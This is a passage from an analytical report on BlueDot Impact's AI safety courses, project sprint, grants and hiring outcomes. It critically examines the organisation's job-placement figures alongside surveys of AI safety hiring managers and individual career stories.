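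The submission figures are more reliable than the judges' ratings. In June, BlueDot recruited project judges through a public advert for the first time. It had previously relied on its staff, its contacts and some facilitators. The new judges may have had different standards, and Jones doesn't say how the two groups would have rated the same projects.

BlueDot made several changes to the project phase at once. It kept participants in the same cohort after the taught part of the course, gave them templates for proposals and write-ups, asked them to set weekly goals, required more feedback from other participants, and showed them examples of top projects. Jones could not tell which changes had helped. Participants often said the main benefit of the project sessions was accountability, including having to set a goal for the week, which fits the later advice to get someone else involved.

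BlueDot separately tested feedback on project proposals. In *Does project proposal feedback result in better final projects?* (BlueDot Impact, October 2024), Jones compared proposals that received staff comments with proposals that did not. The comments suggested ways to narrow the project or make it more novel or useful. Judges later scored the finished work for communication, relevance and research quality, with research quality counting double. Jones found no statistically significant difference in how many people submitted, how many projects were of high quality, or any of the scores. The comparison could have missed a small benefit, but one round of written advice at the start evidently did not improve the results greatly.

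Some participants and one facilitator thought 20 hours was too short for a substantial project, and that several of BlueDot's suggested ideas would take a beginner longer. Many participants ran into programming problems and wanted more technical help. Jones judged that most people's research taste had improved only from "poor" to "okay". Even on the improved course, about seven in ten participants did not finish with a high-quality project, and employers might not use the same standard as the course judges.

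### The sprint and its grants

BlueDot later turned the project phase into a separate course, the *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*. As of late November 2026, participants have 25 hours to produce a published write-up and attend a weekly one-hour check-in with about eight other participants and an AI safety expert. They should have professional coding experience or a few completed projects, a slightly higher bar than the one in the post on whether to do a project at all. People who can't code comfortably may do a written project.

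The expert is there to help choose a project and give quick feedback, which could reduce the time lost on unsuitable papers. BlueDot Impact's advert for mentors describes four weekly check-ins, plus four paid hours of individual support each week. Divided among nine people, the individual support comes to a little under half an hour each per week. This is more than the single round of comments that made no measurable difference in 2024, but BlueDot has not published a similar test of the mentoring.

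BlueDot Impact began funding project costs in April 2024. *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects* offered participants and facilitators £50 to £1,000 for expenses such as rented computing power, paywalled articles or recruiting people for experiments. Larger grants usually required early results. BlueDot aimed to answer within two working days and reimbursed people for what they spent. It would not normally pay for their time, a new laptop, meals or childcare.

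*Rapid Small Grants for the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* sets most grants at $50 to $100 for first experiments, then up to $500 once these show promise. In its wider grants programme, BlueDot Impact counted 77 rapid grants worth over $50,000 in total, or about $650 each, mostly for computing and access to models. It then raised the limit to $10,000 and began funding events and other work. By 2026 BlueDot Impact advertised a limit of $20,000. It also offered separate grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for people leaving a job to enter the field.

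The small grants remove one obstacle, since a replication can fail simply because its author can't afford to run the model. They don't address the larger obstacle for most people, which is that a project takes several evenings and weekends of unpaid work.

### Starting from a problem

BlueDot's advice to newcomers now applies the same idea to whole careers. BlueDot Impact's *About this blog* briefly advises readers to start from a problem they want to solve, not from the jobs that are open. The longer version is probably Li-Lian Ang's *Don't just get a job, solve the problem*, which BlueDot published on 11 November 2026, after the period this report covers. The 2023 course had already taught students to think about what the field needed before looking at vacancies.

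*Stop Applying And Get To Work*, a post on LessWrong, makes a similar case from the applicant's side. Its writer began a full-time move into AI safety in March 2025 and spent about seven months mainly applying for jobs and fellowships. The writer thought the number of applicants was rising so fast that beginners had almost no chance at "entry-level" positions. The post suggests that beginners instead choose the risk they most want to reduce and one to three promising ways to reduce it, find out who is already working on those approaches, and offer those people specific help.

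BlueDot presents a project partly as evidence for employers, whereas this writer wants people to stop trying to look impressive and be useful straight away. In practice the two aims overlap. The writer expects good volunteers to have a better chance of being hired or funded, and one commenter had handed a whole organisation to a volunteer who had been helping competently. However, that is a single success reported by the person who made the decision, and nobody in the discussion counts the volunteers who never got a paid post.

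The writer limits the advice to people who expect advanced AI soon, have struggled to get a position, can motivate themselves and have enough savings. Commenters still worried about the savings condition. One had seen people feel pressure to give up work or study when that would have put their families in financial trouble. Others recommended using four to eight hours a week alongside a job, or putting most of that time into projects while still applying for roles that fit. BlueDot's short project suits these readers better because they can try it without resigning.

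Another commenter pointed out that policy work is harder to begin this way, since it often depends on contacts and credentials, and an uninformed volunteer can do damage. The writer replied that a first contribution could be as small as fixing mistakes on an organisation's website. This is safe enough, but a newcomer would learn very little from it about whether they could do policy work. BlueDot's project posts contain no equivalent of a replication for governance graduates.

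Advice to do things has since become common. *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)* (Madeleine L, 2026) collects suggestions, mostly from conversations at a conference in Oxford that September, and sums up how to get into research as "Do things. Ideally with other people." Working with others is useful because newcomers need to correct their views quickly, which is easier in company.

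## Who hires, and how many graduates found work

A project helps someone get hired only if employers want people with that person's level of experience. In October 2024, Jones wrote that many hiring managers had told BlueDot that newcomers to AI safety mainly lacked critical thinking, clear writing and research taste. Jones considered admitting only people who were already strong in all three, but relatively few applicants would have qualified.

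BlueDot later described a higher bar for getting hired. For *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, BlueDot Impact staff spoke to more than ten hiring managers at organisations working on technical research, policy and communications. The managers struggled most to find people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. The post has no visible date, but BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) lists it between Landes's *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)* and *AI Safety Needs Startups*, which appeared on other sites on 14 February and 7 March 2026. Graduates from 2023 to 2025 would therefore not have seen it during the course.

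| Role | What a strong candidate has done |
|---|---|
| Engineer | Made sound design decisions on complex systems, shipped high-quality code somewhere demanding, and helped junior colleagues with difficult bugs. A lead has also built up a team. |
| Research lead | Taken research from the first question to publication, become a recognised expert, and built a strong professional network. |
| Communications lead | Produced high-quality work for specific audiences, managed large budgets, and thought seriously about AI safety. |
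| Policy lead | Worked directly with government, made contacts there, and turned technical research into clear briefings. |

BlueDot describes these profiles as illustrative composites. Engineering is the only one with a version for people who don't manage others.

Employers did not insist on years of AI safety work, since few people have as many as five years of it. They would accept an excellent record on similar projects elsewhere, or even "a few impressive projects", from someone who could explain in their own terms why AI risk matters. Ideally, the candidate had already made career choices that reflected this concern. Motivation mattered partly because the organisations had fewer than 50 staff and could not match the salaries at large technology companies.

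BlueDot doesn't name the organisations or report how many managers asked for each quality. It concludes that the biggest barrier for capable people is a lack of context, and recommends its own free AGI Strategy course, which it says employers regard as a strong signal of motivation. As a course provider, BlueDot has an interest in that conclusion, so the conclusion needs independent evidence.

### What 80,000 Hours found

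Some support came from a survey that Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd ran for 80,000 Hours in 2025. They heard from 38 people running leading AI safety organisations, as Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, told newsletter readers that September. Asked for the best ways to upskill, several respondents mentioned the same programmes. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* lists these in order:

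1. BlueDot courses
2. the Talos Fellowship
3. MATS
4. GovAI's fellowships
5. the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship
6. the Pivotal Research Fellowship

This is better evidence than BlueDot's own post because another organisation asked the question, but it is still limited. 80,000 Hours doesn't say how many people mentioned each programme, and BlueDot may have come first partly because it had trained far more people than a typical fellowship. Respondents can also recommend a course as a first step without giving it much weight when hiring.

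Several respondents who addressed hiring directly thought that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give enough AI context for jobs other than technical research to someone who was talented or had one to three years' experience in a relevant skill. For policy roles, one to three years of general policy experience seemed to be plenty, and this could include legal work or contributing to public consultations. Respondents also recommended start-ups as places to learn operations and engineering, and told candidates to publish their work and meet people, especially in Washington.

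The one-to-three-year estimate is much more encouraging than BlueDot's profile of a policy lead with a strong network in government. The two are compatible if 80,000 Hours' respondents had ordinary posts in mind and BlueDot's managers were describing the people they found hardest to recruit. The survey also fits BlueDot's 2024 advice to try governance early, since a year or two of policy work would only briefly interrupt another career.

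### Fewer openings for beginners

Interviews like BlueDot's show where applicants are scarce, but not how many beginners get hired. Employers who are asked what they lack will mention the posts they can't fill. An organisation that receives 200 good applications for a junior job has no reason to report a shortage of juniors.

AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) found 69 jobs advertised at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, or about four jobs, were clearly open to people early in their careers, because the title included a word such as "junior" or "fellow" or the description asked for two years' experience or less. Another 46%, about 32 jobs, had explicitly senior titles. Most of the rest had titles that didn't indicate a level, so some of them may have suited beginners. Only 11 of the 69 stated a minimum number of years' experience,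 and the median minimum was four.

The sample is small and leaves out unadvertised jobs and organisations without a public feed of vacancies. The early-career group also excludes jobs asking for three years' experience, although these would suit some of the people 80,000 Hours' respondents had in mind. Even so, four clearly junior jobs across eight organisations is very few, given that BlueDot alone trained thousands of people a year.

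According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on hiring needs, the field has strong programmes for training young researchers but too few senior researchers to mentor them. Each junior hire takes up some of a senior researcher's time, so an organisation with money, useful work and good applicants may still be unable to take on another beginner.

In a 2026 career review, 80,000 Hours described experienced professionals who apply for AI safety jobs that match their background and get rejected early, often because they haven't shown that they understand the organisation's priorities. Senior managers and operations staff were the hardest to find and had the least time to take courses and go to conferences. Many organisations had responded by training and promoting their own junior staff. One expert would accept several fewer years of management experience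 in a candidate who could stand in for the organisation's leaders on strategy.

This makes a 30-hour course more useful to a manager with ten years' experience, who may lack only the context, than to a student, who also needs a skill that someone will pay for. Beginners find it hard to get a first job, but those who do have good prospects of promotion.

### The 2022 alignment course

BlueDot's most detailed evidence that graduates find work comes from an alignment course that began in January 2022, before the team had founded BlueDot. The course received 450 applications and made 342 offers. BlueDot judged from application forms and CVs that 18 of the 342 were working on AI safety when it accepted them. Two years later, staff checked each person's LinkedIn profile, website and other public writing, and surveyed alumni. They counted 123 people working roughly full time on AI safety, and BlueDot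 published the results on its blog on 20 May 2024.

| Group | People | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|---|
| Working on AI safety at the start | 18 | 5% |
| Working on AI safety in 2024 | 123 | 36% |
| Increase | 105 | 31% |
| Of the increase: had not planned an AI safety career ("redirected") | 20 | 6% |
| Of the increase: already hoped to enter the field ("accelerated") | 85 | 25% |

BlueDot gives the 2024 share as 37%, but 123 out of 342 is 36%. A total of about 329 to 336 would give 37%, so BlueDot may have left a few people out of that calculation.

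The bigger problem with the total is that 342 is the number of course places offered. BlueDot had no reliable attendance records in 2022, so some of the 123 who later worked on AI safety may have dropped out early or never attended. The share among people who took the course could still be higher than 36%. If 100 of the 342 never attended, and ten of those 100 later worked on AI safety anyway, the share among participants would be 113 of 242, or 47%, but the other ten could not be credited to the course.

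At £440 a student, the whole course cost about £150,000. If it redirected 20 people, that is about £7,500 each, ignoring any progress the other students made. This would be cheap compared with BlueDot's grants for people leaving a job to enter the field, which now start at $20,000. But BlueDot writes in its analysis that it believes "most of the 20" would not otherwise be working in AI safety, then counts all 20 in its conclusion. If "most" meant 11, the cost would be nearly £13,700 each.

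### How much of this was due to the course

The 20 redirected people are the best evidence that the course made a difference. BlueDot compared their plans from January 2022 with what they did next, and read their survey answers. But people with no career plans in 2022 could have become interested in AI safety for many other reasons over the next two years. They were also already more interested than most, since they had applied for the course.

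For the 85 who already wanted to enter the field, BlueDot claims only that the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them. This is plausible, but BlueDot doesn't say how much sooner. The course added about 21 years of work in total if it saved each of them three months, and 85 years if it saved each of them a year. A few may have gained nothing because they would have found the same job at the same time without the course.

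A comparison group would have helped. Staff could have used the same method to look up the roughly 108 applicants who received no offer. Because BlueDot had presumably rejected weaker applicants, the fairest comparison would have been between people just above and just below the cutoff for an offer. The result might have been uncomfortable for BlueDot, because Jones later found that some people rejected in another round had entered the field anyway.

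The survey answers may also be skewed, because graduates who got a job they liked were probably more willing to reply and to give the course some credit. BlueDot doesn't report how many replied, but MATS did when it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024. Of those alumni, 46% (72 people) responded, and 78% of the respondents were working or interning on alignment or researching it independently. If none of the non-respondents were, the share among all alumni would be 36%. BlueDot's count of 123 is less affected because staff searched for everyone online, but its claims about acceleration depend on the replies.

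BlueDot also decided itself who counted as working on AI safety. It gives no breakdown by job, so readers can't tell how many of the 123 were employed as researchers, living on grants or running courses for other newcomers. In a fundraising document three weeks later, BlueDot described the same 123 people as working in "impactful AI safety roles", a stronger claim than that they worked on AI safety. The count could also be too low, because an online search misses people who don't advertise what they do.

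BlueDot expected later courses to do better because the teaching had improved and there were more jobs. Its courses had also become more selective. The 2022 course offered places to 76% of applicants, but BlueDot later rejected more than half of applicants to AGI Strategy and about 75% of applicants to Frontier AI Governance (BlueDot Impact, 2026). Stronger intakes should produce more graduates with jobs, even if the course itself makes no more difference. But BlueDot was also training many more people, who had to compete with each other for positions.

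### Later claims about jobs

BlueDot's later figures cover many more graduates but come with much less explanation.

| When | Claim | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 123 working roughly full time on AI safety | 342 people offered places in 2022 |
| Spring to September 2025 | About 1,000 in "high-impact jobs" | About 5,000 people trained since 2022 in AI safety, AI policy and biosecurity |
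| November 2026 | 25% find "impactful roles" within six months | Graduates, with no dates or courses specified |
| November 2026 | "100s" working on making AI go well | More than 10,000 people trained since 2022 |

BlueDot Impact gave the figure of 1,000 in a job advert in spring 2025 and repeated it in a plan for new courses. That is about 20% of the 5,000 people trained, well below the 36% from the 2022 course, but most of the 5,000 took a course in 2024 and had little time to change jobs. BlueDot doesn't define a high-impact job or say how many people already had one when they applied. Governance students already working in public policy could have counted from their first day. If 5% of the 5,000 started out in such jobs, as in 2022, they would make up 250 of the 1,000.

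The two figures from November 2026 are hard to reconcile. BlueDot Impact says on its homepage that a quarter of graduates find impactful roles within six months of finishing a course. A quarter of 10,000 is 2,500, but on its *Technical AI Safety* page BlueDot says the number working on making AI go well is in the hundreds. Both could be true if the 25% covers only a few recent courses, if many of the 10,000 never finished, or if "impactful roles" includes biosecurity jobs and short fellowships. Until BlueDot explains the 25%, it isn't a reliable estimate of an applicant's chance of getting a job.

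BlueDot's targets rose faster than its published results. In spring 2025, it planned to place 1,000 people in high-impact roles that year. That September, its *Tech Lead* advert still put the total placed since 2022 at around 1,000, and set a new goal of more than 4,000 by 2027.

### Direct help with finding a job

Besides running courses, BlueDot introduced its best students to experts in 2024. It also shared data on students with partners including Anthropic, GovAI and Constellation, an AI safety research centre. In July 2025, BlueDot Impact's *(Senior) AI Governance Specialist* advert allotted 30% of the job to placement, the same share as for designing and running courses. The specialist would get to know hiring managers, connect graduates with them and track what graduates went on to do. By late 2026, staff were scouting for promising people during the technical course, introducing them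 to employers and fellowship leads, and sharing job leads in an online community. BlueDot also offered one-to-one advice.

BlueDot's numbers for this work are fairly small. The governance advert says Jones directly connected "tens" of graduates to roles. BlueDot Impact's *Planning a career in the age of A(G)I*, an event announcement, says Josh Landes had helped more than 50 people get AI safety jobs through an internal advice programme. If "tens" meant 50, and nobody received help from both, Jones and Landes together would have helped about a tenth of the 1,000 graduates in high-impact jobs.

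Introductions probably help the few who get them a lot. *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, BlueDot Impact's announcement of a panel in May 2026, said that hiring for non-research roles depends mostly on referrals and familiarity with the field. People from outside therefore have no clear way in, and an introduction from BlueDot gives them one. However, BlueDot gives the most help to those it considers most promising, who were also the most likely to find a job without it. Someone choosing a course can count on the reading and discussions, but not on an introduction.

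### What the search was like

Cameron Holmes had spent more than a decade building software products in finance and had led a team of product managers. While working full time and raising two young daughters, Holmes took BlueDot's alignment course, completed a technical project, got career advice from 80,000 Hours and went to conferences. Ten applications led to no interviews. After 18 months of exploring the field, Holmes became a research manager at MATS in January 2025, on substantially lower pay. The family had agreed in advance on the minimum income they could live on, and had ruled out short-term or grant-funded work because they needed stability.

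Holmes would count as a success in a study like the one from 2022, probably among the "accelerated", but it would be very hard to say how much of that was due to BlueDot. The project, the advice and the contacts all gave Holmes some experience in the field, but just before leaving finance Holmes had also helped run an internship programme much like the work at MATS. Depending on when the course ended, Holmes might also have counted as a failure in a tally taken after six months.

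Other searches were longer or less certain. BlueDot (2025) featured Ashyana-Jasmine Kachra on its podcast. She has a politics degree and received 700 job rejections before becoming an AI ethics and safety manager at Google DeepMind. The podcast is about people who made it into the field, so it is unlikely to feature anyone who gave up after that many rejections. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* describes its writer living on commercial projects while taking a short BlueDot course, redesigning a portfolio and offering to work for AI safety organisations.

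BlueDot held its panel on generalists, such as programme managers and chiefs of staff, on 22 May 2026. The speakers described an urgent shortage of people. Some attendees had just been rejected from a new residency for training generalists, and they asked in the online chat how a field so short of talent could be so selective. The panel advised them to produce work that others could easily judge and to show that they took the risks seriously. One attendee, a UCLA student, thought this advice would help people compete with other applicants but did not answer the question.

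Part of the answer is that the field lacks people who can work with little supervision, while many applicants still need it. Rejecting them can also put them off the field. The same student went from never having trained a model to joining a research programme within six months, thanks largely to encouragement from older members of a university club. A friend spent over two hours applying to that club's introductory programme, was turned down, and lost all interest in AI safety. BlueDot's job figures cover only the people it admitted, so they leave out anyone who gave up after it rejected them.
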